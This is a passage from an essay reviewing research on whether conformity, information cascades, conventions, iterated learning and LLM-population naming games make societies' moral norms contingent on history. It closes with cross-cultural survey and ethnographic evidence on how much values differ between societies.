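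In a wine tasting, participants saw invented ratings in which four earlier tasters all preferred the first wine to the second. The two wines were the same, and participants favoured the first only 66 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The ratings also placed a third wine above the second, but the experimenters had added vinegar to the third, so only 17 percent of participants favoured it over the second. Increasing the displayed number of signatures on a petition from under 100 to over a million raised the share of people willing to sign from 62 to 67 percent.

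The most direct test of false popularity is Salganik and Watts's 2008 experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, which had 12,207 participants. After the songs had built up real download counts, the researchers inverted the ranking in two worlds by swapping the displayed counts of the most and least popular songs, the second most and second least popular, and so on through all 24 pairs. They found that false popularity became real over time for most songs, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

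Van de Rijt reads the same data more optimistically. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the inversion had promoted the song that the independent group liked less. In all 20, the promoted song's advantage shrank in both worlds. Among the second half of participants, the best song got more downloads than the worst, 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The two readings are compatible, because a false ranking can give a bad song many extra downloads even as its lead shrinks. But the experiment stopped before this process had finished.

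Van de Rijt found a similar drift in the original Music Lab data. In 15 of the 16 influence worlds, the ranking of songs by downloads was closer to the independent group's ranking in the second half of the experiment than in the first half. In the first experiment, the correlations rose from 0.57–0.69 to 0.73–0.81, about as high as they would have been if nobody had copied. These correlations compare only the order of the songs, and van de Rijt doesn't dispute that the size of each song's success varied between worlds. Similarly, if history were rerun, the same one of two rules might always have more supporters, but with 55 percent support in some runs and 95 percent in others.

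Most of these reanalyses measured how people respond to a very large majority, but support for the worse option could fall from 90 percent and still level off above 50. In the worked example with a pull of 10 points, people who see 90 percent support for the worse option choose it only 55 percent of the time. The worse option keeps its majority permanently, even though that drop looks like correction.

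Van de Rijt ran a new experiment long enough to check this possibility. He recruited 5,068 people online and gave them seven choices between two options, such as two film stars running for president or two pieces of modern art. These are the mostly taste-based questions on which Gelastopoulos and colleagues found no lock-in. He picked pairs that were hard to choose between, but one option in each pair was clearly less popular, chosen by between 31 and 41 percent of people deciding alone. He then gave the less popular option a false head start of roughly 93 percent of earlier choices.

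The first hundred participants chose the inferior option about half the time, and the next hundred chose it somewhat less often. By the end, about 3,500 people had answered, and the better option led on all seven questions. The inferior options received between 34 and 43 percent of participants' choices, close to their share when nobody could see any counts. On these questions, at least, a huge accident at the start had almost no effect on the final result.

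In another version of the experiment, van de Rijt let each participant choose only from the options that two randomly selected predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same one, the computer made that choice automatically. Under this rule, the worse option became locked in on two of the seven questions. When 93 percent of people hold one view, two random predecessors will differ only 13 percent of the time, so very few newcomers have a choice.

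This restricted version seems closer to how people acquire their first morals. A child in a village where everyone follows one religion doesn't see a count of the world's believers next to two equally accessible options. Van de Rijt says his argument leaves out cases where people cannot easily reach the less popular option, where others punish them for choosing it, or where an option becomes more useful as more people adopt it. All three conditions are common with norms. His results are good evidence that the urge to copy alone is not enough to keep a society in error, but they don't show that societies usually escape error.

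### When people see only who is ahead

The political worlds, by contrast, had not converged, either with one another or with the independent worlds. Replying to van de Rijt later in 2019, Macy and colleagues put this down to the kind of information participants saw. In Music Lab, each download of an unpopular song raised its count, which weakened the signal that it was unpopular and made the next person slightly more likely to download it. In the political experiment, participants saw only which party was more favourable to a statement, so a Democrat who broke with the trend usually changed nothing on the next person's screen.

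Such a signal keeps its full strength until the other option takes the lead, which becomes less likely the longer the first has led. In the worked example with a pull of 10 points, the worse option has a 13 percent chance of ever losing a lead of ten people, and about a one in 23,000 chance of ever losing a lead of fifty.

The theory therefore predicts a lack of convergence in an experiment designed this way, so the finding doesn't contradict van de Rijt's results. The disagreement is about which design is closer to real life. Macy and colleagues argue that people usually know which party backs a policy but not by how much, which seems right for most political issues. Gelastopoulos and colleagues add some support, because they found jumps at 50 percent even in experiments that displayed the full counts. But people sometimes learn from opinion polls, elections and visible defections that a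 majority is shrinking, and then a moral consensus could unravel as van de Rijt describes.

### Copying because others may know better

People can also settle on an error without wanting to conform. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades, in which each person sensibly treats earlier choices as evidence. Laboratory versions use two urns, one with mostly red balls and one with mostly blue. The experimenter secretly picks an urn, and participants take turns drawing a ball privately, putting it back, and guessing aloud which urn it came from.

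Suppose each ball points to the correct urn two thirds of the time. If the first two people both guess red, the third should guess red even after drawing a blue ball, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's guess, so they should also guess red whatever they draw, and so should everyone after them. If people follow their own ball whenever the evidence is balanced, a cascade starts as soon as one urn has two more guesses than the other. The chance that the cascade is wrong is (1/3)<sup>2</sup> / [(1/3)<sup>2</sup> + (2/3)<sup>2</sup>], or one in five. A thousand people could then agree on the wrong urn, although their thousand balls together would almost certainly have identified the right one.

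Real participants are less rational than this, and the group benefits. Van de Rijt reanalysed an experiment by Jacob Goeree and colleagues (2007) in which 20 or 40 people guessed in sequence and were paid for correct answers. When about 90 percent of earlier guesses were wrong, 77 percent of participants guessed wrong, and when 64 percent were wrong, 57 percent did. People gave their own ball more weight than they should have, so their guesses gave later participants new evidence. For the same reason, a few people who stubbornly report their own moral reactions may do more to correct a shared error than a larger number who reasonably defer to the majority.

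However, the analogy has a serious limit, because upbringing partly shapes moral reactions. The balls come from the same urn whatever anyone guesses, and all the models above also treat the appeal of each option as fixed. But if growing up under a rule makes it feel right, an early accident changes the evidence, and people who consult their own judgment will tend to confirm the accident.

### Showing people the best instead of the most popular

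Social influence doesn't have to make outcomes unpredictable. *Aligning Popularity and Quality in Online Cultural Markets* analyses a model of an online market in which people try products before deciding whether to buy. If the site ranks products by quality, social influence always makes the market more efficient, and the final outcome no longer depends on early luck.

In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) tested this idea with real people. They divided 1,621 participants among sixteen worlds of about 100 people and showed them a list of ten science stories, which each person could read and recommend. In four worlds, the most recommended stories came first. In another four, the stories were ranked by quality, measured as the share of a story's readers who recommended it. All eight of these worlds showed how popular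 each story was. The other eight hid popularity and ranked the stories either by quality or at random.

Stories' success varied significantly less between worlds when they were ranked by quality than when they were ranked by popularity. Abeliuk and colleagues could not detect a difference in unpredictability between the quality-ranked worlds and those without popularity information, but they estimate that they would have needed 16 to 50 worlds of each type to detect differences of the size they saw. The quality ranking still produced blockbusters, but made them more likely to be the same stories in each world.

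Part of this result follows from the method. The team estimated quality by pooling the behaviour of readers in all sixteen worlds, so the four worlds that combined the quality ranking with popularity information listed the stories in the same order at any given moment. Any shared order, even an arbitrary one, would have pushed those worlds towards the same winners. The measure is still useful because it separates how many people came across a story from what they thought after reading it. Someone collecting moral judgments for an AI system could try to do the same by asking people before they see anyone else's answer, but unlike the experiment, they would have only one history to sample from.

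## Do models of cultural evolution predict one outcome or many?

The participants in all these experiments made their choices within weeks or months of one another. Norms can last far longer than the people who hold them, so each generation has to learn them from the one before. Models of cultural evolution track a norm across many generations. Some predict that reruns of history would end in different places, and others predict that the starting point would eventually stop mattering. The predictions differ mostly because the models use different assumptions about how people learn, whom they learn from and how long history runs.

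### Drift and conformity

In the simplest model, a population has two competing norms, and each member of a new generation adopts the norm of a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. The share of people who hold each norm changes by chance until one norm dies out, a process biologists call drift. A norm's chance of becoming universal equals its starting share, so a norm that 30 percent of people hold at the start becomes universal in 30 percent of reruns.

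Drift is slower in larger populations. With *N* people in each generation, the share of variation that lies between reruns after *t* generations is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*t*</sup>. After 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years, this share is 63 percent in a village of 100 people and 1 percent in a population of 10,000. Drift could therefore give isolated villages different customs, but it explains little about large societies unless their members learn from very few people. If a country takes its norms from a hundred priests, the relevant *N* is closer to 100 than to the country's population.

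Conformist transmission, in which people are disproportionately likely to copy the majority, can lead reruns of history to different outcomes in a population of any size. Suppose each learner looks at three people chosen at random and adopts the norm that at least two of them hold. If 60 percent of one generation hold a norm, about 65 percent of the next will, then 72, 80, 90 and 97 percent in the generations after that. If the norm starts at 40 percent, it falls to 3 percent in five generations.

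Theorists used to treat conformity as central to explaining why arbitrary traditions survive. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024) note that recent work on cognitive biases has challenged this view. Adding a bias to the example shows why. Suppose a norm goes against people's inclinations, so some of each generation abandon it after learning it. If 5 percent abandon it, the norm can still hold steady at 94 percent of the population, provided it starts above 56 percent. If more than one in nine abandon it, the norm dies out however many people held it at the start.

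### Punishment can stabilise almost anything

Punishment can keep a norm in place even when everyone would prefer to break it. For example, mourners in a group of 20 people might be expected to fast, and each loses 5 units by fasting. Anyone who disapproves of a mourner eating can make that mourner lose 1 unit. A mourner then loses less by fasting if more than five people punish eating, and less by eating if fewer than five do. The group can therefore settle at universal fasting or at none, whether or not fasting does any good.

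Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, proved a general version of this result. Punishing people is a burden, so those who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can exploit those who do it, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain. Boyd and Richerson solved this problem with a strategy of also punishing anyone who fails to punish. Under that strategy, almost any behaviour can be stable once it is common, even if it harms the whole group. Henrich and Boyd added that a weak tendency to conform may be enough to sustain punishment, because enforcing a norm is only a small burden when nearly everyone obeys it.

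Boyd and Richerson's result is probably the strongest theoretical reason to expect many outcomes. Van de Rijt explicitly left punishment out of his argument that popular errors tend to correct themselves. But Boyd and Richerson's result concerns how a norm persists once it is common, and some norms may be much more likely than others to become common. Groups with ruinous norms may also shrink or start to imitate more successful neighbours.

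### Rare mistakes and very long waits

The economist Peyton Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied populations in which people occasionally make mistakes. He found that if mistakes are rare enough, a population typically spends almost all of its time in the long run at one particular convention, which he called stochastically stable. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reached a similar conclusion for a finite population with continual random changes of behaviour.

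In a simple coordination game, two people meet and each plays A or B. They get 3 each if both play A, 2 each if both play B, and nothing if they differ. If a fraction *x* of the population plays A, playing A earns 3*x* on average and playing B earns 2(1 − *x*), so A is the better choice when *x* is above 40 percent. A society that plays B will therefore tip to A once more than 40 percent of its members switch, but a society that plays A will tip to B only once more than 60 percent switch.

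Suppose ten people repeatedly choose between conventions A and B. Each picks the best response to the previous round, but one time in ten a player slips and picks the other option. The group leaves B only when at least five players slip in the same round, which happens about once in 600 rounds. Leaving A takes at least seven slips, which happens about once in 110,000 rounds. Over a long enough run, the group plays A more than 99 percent of the time, whichever convention it started with.

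With a hundred people, leaving B takes 41 slips in the same round, which happens about once in 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> rounds. At one round a day, the average wait is about 400 times the age of the universe. The model therefore predicts that all reruns favour the same convention in the very long run, but that a large population can keep a convention it reached by accident for longer than any civilisation lasts.

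Newton (2008), in *Coalitional stochastic stability*, treats this long wait as a problem for the theory and suggests that it would be shorter if groups of people could change their behaviour together. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability* (2000) shows that change is also faster when it can happen in small steps, with stable points along the way. For example, a society might tolerate a forbidden religion in private long before it does so in public.

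The wait also depends on who meets whom. Sandholm surveys models whose predictions do not depend on history and argues that only those with local interaction are credible. Suppose people stand in a circle and each plays only with the two people next to them. Someone with one A neighbour and one B neighbour earns 1.5 on average from A and 1 from B, so they choose A. If two adjacent people in a B society play A by mistake at the same time, each now has an A neighbour and keeps playing A. Their other neighbours switch to A in the next round, and A spreads around the circle. A larger circle contains more pairs who might make this mistake, so A starts to spread sooner.

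Even quick convergence need not favour the best convention. If the game were changed so that playing B earned 2 whatever the other person did, A would be the better choice only when more than two thirds of people played it, so an A society would tip once more than a third played B. In the long run, mistakes would favour B, although everyone would earn more if they all played A. If moral norms worked like this, agreement between reruns would be evidence that a norm is hard to dislodge, not that it is good.

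### Learning from people who also had to learn

In Young's model, people know the available options and what they would gain from each, but a child has to work out the norm from what others do. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses this process for languages, though the mathematics applies to anything people learn by observation. Each learner sees some of the previous learner's behaviour, infers a rule that explains it, and then produces behaviour for the next learner. To infer the rule, the learner combines the evidence with a prior, which represents how readily they would adopt each rule before seeing any evidence.

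If learners sample from their beliefs, someone who thinks a rule is 80 percent likely to be right adopts it 80 percent of the time. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, over generations of such learners, the chance of a learner holding a given rule approaches that rule's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed. This happens because the prior influences every generation, while the original behaviour enters the chain only once. The proof requires that all learners share the same prior and that every rule can eventually give way to every other.

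Suppose people hold either a lenient norm or a strict one. Their shared prior favours the lenient norm by 60 to 40, and they follow their own norm 95 percent of the time. One chain starts with a lenient teacher and another with a strict one. The table shows how many percentage points more likely a learner in the first chain is to be lenient than a learner in the second.

| Acts each learner observes | Gap after 20 generations | Gap after 100 generations |
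|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 0 points |
| 3 | 56 points | 6 points |
| 5 | 91 points | 63 points |

All the chains converge on a 60 percent chance of leniency, but they converge much more slowly when learners have better evidence. With only five observations per learner, most of the first teacher's effect remains after 2,500 years. Real children see far more than five acts, although much of what they see is ambiguous. The effect of history may also last longer for a whole moral code than for a single rule. According to an analysis listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the starting point of a system of *n* yes-or-no settings stops mattering after a number of generations that grows no faster than *n* log *n*.

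Reruns can end with different norms even when the starting norm no longer has any effect. In a single chain, the norm at any late date would be lenient in about 60 percent of reruns and strict in the rest. In a very large population where each person learns from one random member of the previous generation, every rerun would end with the same mixture, 60 percent lenient and 40 percent strict. Griffiths and Kalish also considered learners who always adopt the rule they think most probable. These learners can exaggerate the prior, and in one example a slight preference for a language had the same long-run effect as a strong one.

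In an experiment reported by Kalish (2007), each person in a chain learned a mathematical relationship from the answers of earlier participants. As the theory predicted, the chains ended at relationships that reflected the learners' own biases.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber had earlier proposed a less mathematical version of the same idea, which he called cultural attraction. He argued that people rarely copy an idea exactly but rebuild it from fragments, and that their versions tend to change in the same directions because people find some forms more memorable or compelling. The prior in iterated learning is one way to represent this tendency.

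Emotion may affect which norms survive. In a 2002 paper on the genealogy of norms, the philosopher Shaun Nichols compared the rules in Erasmus's sixteenth-century manual of manners for boys with present-day etiquette. Rules against disgusting acts, such as those involving bodily fluids, were more likely to survive than the other rules. This fits the idea that emotion helps preserve norms, but the evidence comes from one book and one cultural tradition. People today may also find an act more disgusting because the rule against it survived.

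Iterated learning becomes much more sensitive to history when people learn from several others. Kenny Smith's *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (2009) used the same prior and error rate as in the table above and gave each learner three observations. When all three came from one person, the favoured option settled at 60 percent of the population. When they could come from different people, the favoured option ended at 98 percent if it started above about 45 percent; otherwise, the other option took over. Smith's learners had to choose a single option to explain mixed evidence, which led them to side with the majority even though the model gave them no wish to conform. Smith acknowledges that learners who understood that their teachers disagreed might behave differently.

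### Groups that invent a convention

The word "spam" is an example of a social convention (Baronchelli, 2017). Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, had groups of 24 people create conventions like this from nothing. In each round, the experimenters paired participants and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both partners typed a name for it, and they won money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Participants saw only their own and their partners' choices, did not know how many others were playing, and were not rewarded for group-wide agreement.

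When anyone could meet anyone, every group agreed on a single name by round 22. When participants could meet only four fixed neighbours, no group agreed within 25 rounds, and on average the most popular name reached only a third of the participants. Local contact helped A to spread around the circle in the earlier example, but A had a higher payoff than B, whereas all the names here had the same payoff. Local contact can therefore speed the spread of a better norm, but it can also allow equally good norms to persist side by side.

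The design gave different groups no reason to choose the same name. This is the clearest experimental case of a norm that everyone in a group follows but that could easily have been different. However, the participants had no prior attachment to any of the names and lost nothing by giving one up.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, then tested how easily such a convention could be overturned. They recruited 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30 and waited for each group to agree on a name. They then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five, where confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, the new name spread to at least 72 percent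 of the other participants. One group where the new name failed to spread had just one confederate fewer than a group where it succeeded.

Confederates who make up a quarter of the group are enough to establish a new name, even though neither name pays more, because they never give in and participants judge from limited experience. If a participant remembers their last twelve encounters, the chance that most were with confederates is 1.4 percent when confederates make up 25 percent of the people they meet, and 0.07 percent when they make up 15 percent. Each participant who switches makes the new name look more common to everyone else.

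Centola and colleagues stress that 25 percent is not a universal threshold. In their model, the threshold varies with the length of people's memories, and emotional commitment to a norm could make people more resistant to changing it. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments by Andreoni and colleagues (2021) in which measurable features of a population predicted the tipping point. But even if the threshold is predictable, history is still contingent if luck determines whether a committed minority of that size ever forms. Committed minorities also make the long waits in Young's model look less relevant to real societies, since activists don't choose the unpopular option by accident or return to the majority's choice in the next round.

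### Conventions among language models

With language models, researchers can repeat this kind of experiment hundreds of times from the same starting point. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli put 24 copies of a model into each population. In each interaction, two copies each chose a letter from a list and gained points if their letters matched. Each copy could see the results of its own last five interactions. Populations of all four models they tested agreed on a letter, usually within 15 rounds.

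Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when a single copy of the model with no memory showed no preference. When choosing between Q and M, for example, the model picked M 51 percent of the time on its first turn, which is consistent with no preference. By its third turn, this had risen to 56 percent, because the model responded differently to equivalent histories when the two letters were swapped. Repeated interaction then amplified the imbalance. The committed group needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 percent of the population, depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on.

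In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied population size. They recorded each model's response to every possible memory and used those responses to simulate much larger groups. In small groups, early luck could make either of two words win. Above a certain size, which ranged from two copies to about ten thousand, every population of a given model that reached agreement chose the same word. Different models could still choose different words. When asked to agree on "her" or "his", populations of Qwen and Phi tended towards "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama tended towards "his".

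Large populations removed the role of luck among the language models, whereas in Young's model they preserved accidents almost indefinitely. The two results are compatible because the language models began with empty memories, while Young's societies began with an established convention. A large society choosing a norm for the first time may be quite predictable, but if it has inherited an unlikely norm from a small founding group, its size can keep that norm in place.

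The outcome can also depend on who interacts with whom. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 copies of a language model on different networks. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. In one of the two exceptions, large GPT-4o populations always chose "she" over "he" when every copy could meet every other. When each copy had only four neighbours, "he" won 95 percent of runs with 10,000 copies and all runs with 100,000. Neither result was due to chance, but the result on one network would have led to the wrong prediction for the other.

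Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg suggested that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models, when questioned, described the game as having one opponent, and that memorising the result would not explain why committed minorities succeed. This is a good defence of the claim that interaction shapes the outcome, but the experiments are not a rerun of human culture, since each model had already learned from the products of one human history.

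### From conventions to values

In naming games, players gain only by choosing the same name as their partners. Norms about greetings or property are partly like this, because it helps to know what others will do. Someone who believes that animal suffering matters benefits much less from agreement, unless people punish those who disagree. The convention models therefore apply more directly to norms than to value priorities.

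Young's argument also requires that the payoffs stay the same whichever convention a society has. This is doubtful for values, because a society's values affect what its members count as a benefit. Suppose that people who grow up with A get 3 from agreeing on A and 2 from agreeing on B, and that people who grow up with B get the reverse. Either society now switches only when more than 60 percent of its members play the other convention. Rare mistakes no longer favour either convention, so they don't make different reruns likely to reach the same result.

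Iterated learning predicts one outcome only if the prior is the same in every rerun of history. Some of the prior may be innate, such as a readiness to feel disgust or to care for children. But learners can also acquire their priors from their culture, as *Model 16*, a tutorial on Bayesian iterated learning, notes. If a religious upbringing makes some moral rules easier to learn than others, histories with different religions could move towards different endpoints. Learners may also differ within one society. *When Extremists Win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) found that the learners with the strongest biases can then have a disproportionate effect on the result, so that it doesn't match the population's average prior.

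The relative strength of the shared and inherited parts of the prior is an empirical question, but counting which norms are common around the world will not answer it. Smith warns against inferring the biases of language learners from the distribution of languages, because a slight bias and a strong one can produce nearly the same distribution. In his model, about 98 or 99 percent of the population ended up using the favoured option whether the prior was 51 percent or 90 percent. Likewise, a norm found in nearly every society could reflect a strong human inclination, or a very slight one amplified by many generations of learning from the majority.

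## How much do societies' values differ, and how much of the difference comes from their past?

The models don't establish how strong the shared human inclinations are, so this section turns to the values that societies actually hold. Comparing existing societies is an imperfect substitute for rerunning history, and it can mislead in two directions. Shared ancestry and borrowing make societies more alike than independent reruns would be, which hides how much their values depend on accidents of history. Societies also differ in climate, disease and wealth, and the effects of those differences can be mistaken for accidents of history.

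Anthropologists call the lack of independence between societies Galton's problem, and it greatly reduces the evidence a sample provides. Suppose a sample of 60 societies consists of 12 clusters of five neighbours, and the correlation between neighbours on some norm is 0.5. The sample then provides as much evidence about how common the norm is as 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20 independent societies would.

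### A shared order of priorities

Agreement between societies is easiest to find in how they rank values. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared how people in 63 nations rated the importance of specific values as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7. They grouped the values into ten broad types. Their data came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students in 54.

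Benevolence (helpfulness, honesty and loyalty towards the people one is close to) came first in all three sets. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (concern for everyone, including outsiders) came next. Power came last, just below tradition and stimulation. To see whether this order held within nations, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's average ratings of the ten values with the average for all the other nations. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

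Black African samples were the main exception. On average, their participants rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little importance, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. The African student samples had a mean correlation of only 0.73 with the worldwide order but 0.94 with the rest of their own region. The data from some of these samples were unreliable, but noise alone would not make their rankings so similar. Human societies can evidently sustain at least one other ranking, though we can't tell from the ratings whether history or present living conditions produced it.

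Schwartz and Bardi also tested whether nations had copied their priorities from their neighbours, in which case each nation should resemble its own region more than the world. Outside Africa, correlations with the region were on average only 0.01 higher than correlations with the world. This is good evidence against copying between neighbours, but the test would not detect influences that reached every region, such as colonial rule or a common model of schooling. Schooling is a particular concern because the two largest sets of samples consisted of teachers and students.

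Part of the agreement may also come from the questionnaire. Every nation rated the same items, so some of what they agreed on may be the appeal of those items rather than of the ten broad values. Schwartz and Bardi randomly split the items into two halves, 20 times, and compared the ratings of the ten values. After a correction for the shorter length, the correlation between halves averaged 0.82. They conclude that the order of the values probably doesn't depend on the particular items, but this correlation is lower than the typical one between one nation and the rest.

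Schwartz and Bardi suggest that values fall in this order because groups need cooperation among their members most, then productive work, then some room for people to satisfy their own desires. If so, societies with different histories would tend toward the same order, and a society that taught its children to prize power over honesty would function badly. They consider this explanation plausible but acknowledge that they have no definitive evidence for it.

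### How much of the variation lies between countries

Whether two countries rank values in the same order doesn't show how much their people's values overlap, so Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, looked at individuals. They used three questionnaires: one given to 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, another given to representative samples in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and only conformity values looked like good candidates for values shared within a national culture.

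The relevant measure of how much societies' values differ is the share of all variation between individuals that lies between countries, which is the same kind of measure as the earlier yardstick for reruns. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, report that Fischer and Schwartz found this share to be 2 to 12 percent on average for values. *Personality traits across countries* puts it at 1.8 percent for personality traits.

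These shares imply gaps between countries' averages. If those averages follow a bell curve, and so do people's values within each country, a share of 12 percent means that the average gap between two randomly chosen countries is 0.42 within-country standard deviations. The distributions of values in two countries that far apart overlap by 83 percent. With a share of 2 percent, the average gap is 0.16 standard deviations and the overlap is 94 percent.

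*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compared 60 countries in the World Values Survey, pair by pair, on 22 variables that included value priorities, moral attitudes and trust. On average, the answers from two countries overlapped by 84 percent. The overlap was 91 percent between religious denominations, 96 percent between income groups and 97 percent between men and women. Country therefore made more difference than religion, income or sex, but most of the variation was still between people in the same country.

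### Morals in the ethnographic record

Surveys miss most small-scale societies, and their respondents have usually been to school. Ethnographies cover a wider range of ways of life. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) searched ethnographies of 60 societies, from hunter-gatherer bands to modern states, for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

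The researchers read 3,460 paragraphs and found relevant judgments in 761 of them. Of the 962 judgments, 961 were favourable. The exception came from an ethnographer who reported that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired people who showed they were unafraid by stealing openly. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as respecting property.

The method partly explains why the result is so lopsided. Coders were allowed to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, so a neutral description could be recorded as a favourable judgment. There was also much less evidence for some morals than for others. Curry and colleagues found approval of respect for property in 54 societies but approval of dividing disputed resources in only nine. If the societies were independent, and none of the 54 was an exception, there could still be exceptions in as many as about 5 percent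 of all societies, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With only nine societies, that limit rises to 28 percent. The researchers chose their sample to reduce Galton's problem but accept that some of it remains, so the true limits are higher.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies in *Moral universals*, using software to count words associated with each moral. They again found most of the seven in most societies. Cultural region accounted for 0.4 to 5.6 percent of the variation in how often paragraphs used each type of word.

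But counting words is a crude measure of moral approval, so the larger sample adds less than its size suggests. The dictionary for family values includes "clan" and "nanna", which can appear in a passage that expresses no approval. When Alfano and colleagues checked the software against the earlier human coding, it flagged 579 paragraphs for family values, of which the human coders had marked only 110. It predicted fairness in 58 percent of the original societies, while the human coders had found it in 15 percent.

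The examples that Alfano and colleagues read themselves are more revealing. An ethnographer of the !Kung San in southern Africa reported that they did not value fighting and that their heroes were healers. Pashtun families encouraged children to steal from other houses as a mark of self-reliance. In one account, the Navajo had a strict duty to repay every debt, but in another they had no moral obligation to reciprocate. Alfano and colleagues read these cases as conflicts between cooperative morals, in which bravery, for instance, outweighs property. That may be right, but a theory that can explain any exception this way is hard to refute. It also implies that societies can rank the same morals differently, and that alone can lead them to judge the same act differently.

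Curry and colleagues had the same impression from their own material. Some societies seemed to put family above the group, while others did the reverse. Nearly all recognised property, but they differed on who could own what, and some allowed slavery. A rerun of history might therefore be very likely to produce a rule against theft, but much less certain to produce one against slavery.

### Where societies part

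In a comment published with Curry's study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that morality covers much more than cooperation. He doubted that any culture is morally indifferent to sex or to the treatment of the dead, and thought it implausible that people condemn bestiality because it makes someone a bad cooperator. The surveys strengthen his objection, because countries differ most on sexual norms.

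Hanel and colleagues found that the overlap between countries was as low as 6 percent on how justifiable people find acts such as homosexuality and abortion. On a scale where 10 is the most accepting answer, the average was 1.63 in Pakistan and 6.69 in the Netherlands. On violence within the family, the lowest overlap was 28 percent, between Rwanda and Sweden, although the average Rwandan still considered such violence more wrong than right. Fewer than 1 percent of all the comparisons in the study showed two groups that were more different than similar, and all of those were between countries. The average overlap of 84 percent is accurate, but it is little help to anyone deciding what to say about homosexuality to people in both Pakistan and the Netherlands.

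Societies can also share a priority and disagree about what it requires. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The behaviours that came to mind differed across the three countries. In a second study, with 677 participants, people could usually match behaviour from another country to the value it was meant to express, even when they wouldn't have made the connection themselves.

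Societies that share a value can differ by much more than which example of it occurs to people first. Hanel and colleagues cite evidence that Turkish people value equality as much as people in other European countries do but support gender equality less. Turkish people who cared more about equality in the abstract were, if anything, slightly less likely to favour it between men and women. A system that learned how much people value equality would find no difference between Turkey and the other countries, and would then apply the word "equality" to gender, where they disagree.

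### Growing apart while growing richer

A survey taken at one date can't show whether the differences are shrinking. In 1981 the political scientist Ronald Inglehart began organising a worldwide survey to test a theory of modernisation, as Roughly Daily's *Your values become your destiny* recounts. He expected people who escaped poverty to start thinking differently, as people had in the past when they joined the middle classes. If every society changes this way, growing wealth should eventually make their values more alike.

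*Worldwide divergence of values*, by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, analysed survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that the countries' values had moved further apart. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression, and most between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Acceptance of divorce, abortion, homosexuality and similar matters rose steadily in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed level in other regions.

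Countries with similar incomes per person still tended to hold similar values throughout the period, but values didn't change in the same direction in every society that grew richer. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024) compares Canada and Hong Kong, where wealth per person grew by similar amounts between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. The importance people placed on teaching children to work hard fell in Canada and rose in Hong Kong.

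Two societies' values can grow further apart for decades even if they will eventually converge. Suppose acceptance of divorce follows the same S-shaped path in two countries but passes 50 percent in 2000 in one and in 2030 in the other. If the curve is fairly gradual, the gap between them is 17 points in 1980, 46 points in 2015 and 17 points again in 2050. Someone who had data only from 1980 to 2015 would report strong divergence, even though both countries were heading for the same level of acceptance. Such a delay could explain why Hong Kong lags behind Canada on homosexuality. The two countries' movement in opposite directions on hard work is harder to explain this way, unless the path itself reverses at some point.

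Inglehart came to think that a society's starting point mattered. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), he and Wayne Baker found that economic development went together with a shift away from traditional values, but that even after development, societies' values still reflected a Protestant, Orthodox, Islamic, Confucian or communist past. On their account, societies' values change in a similar direction but remain different.

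### Ancestry or surroundings

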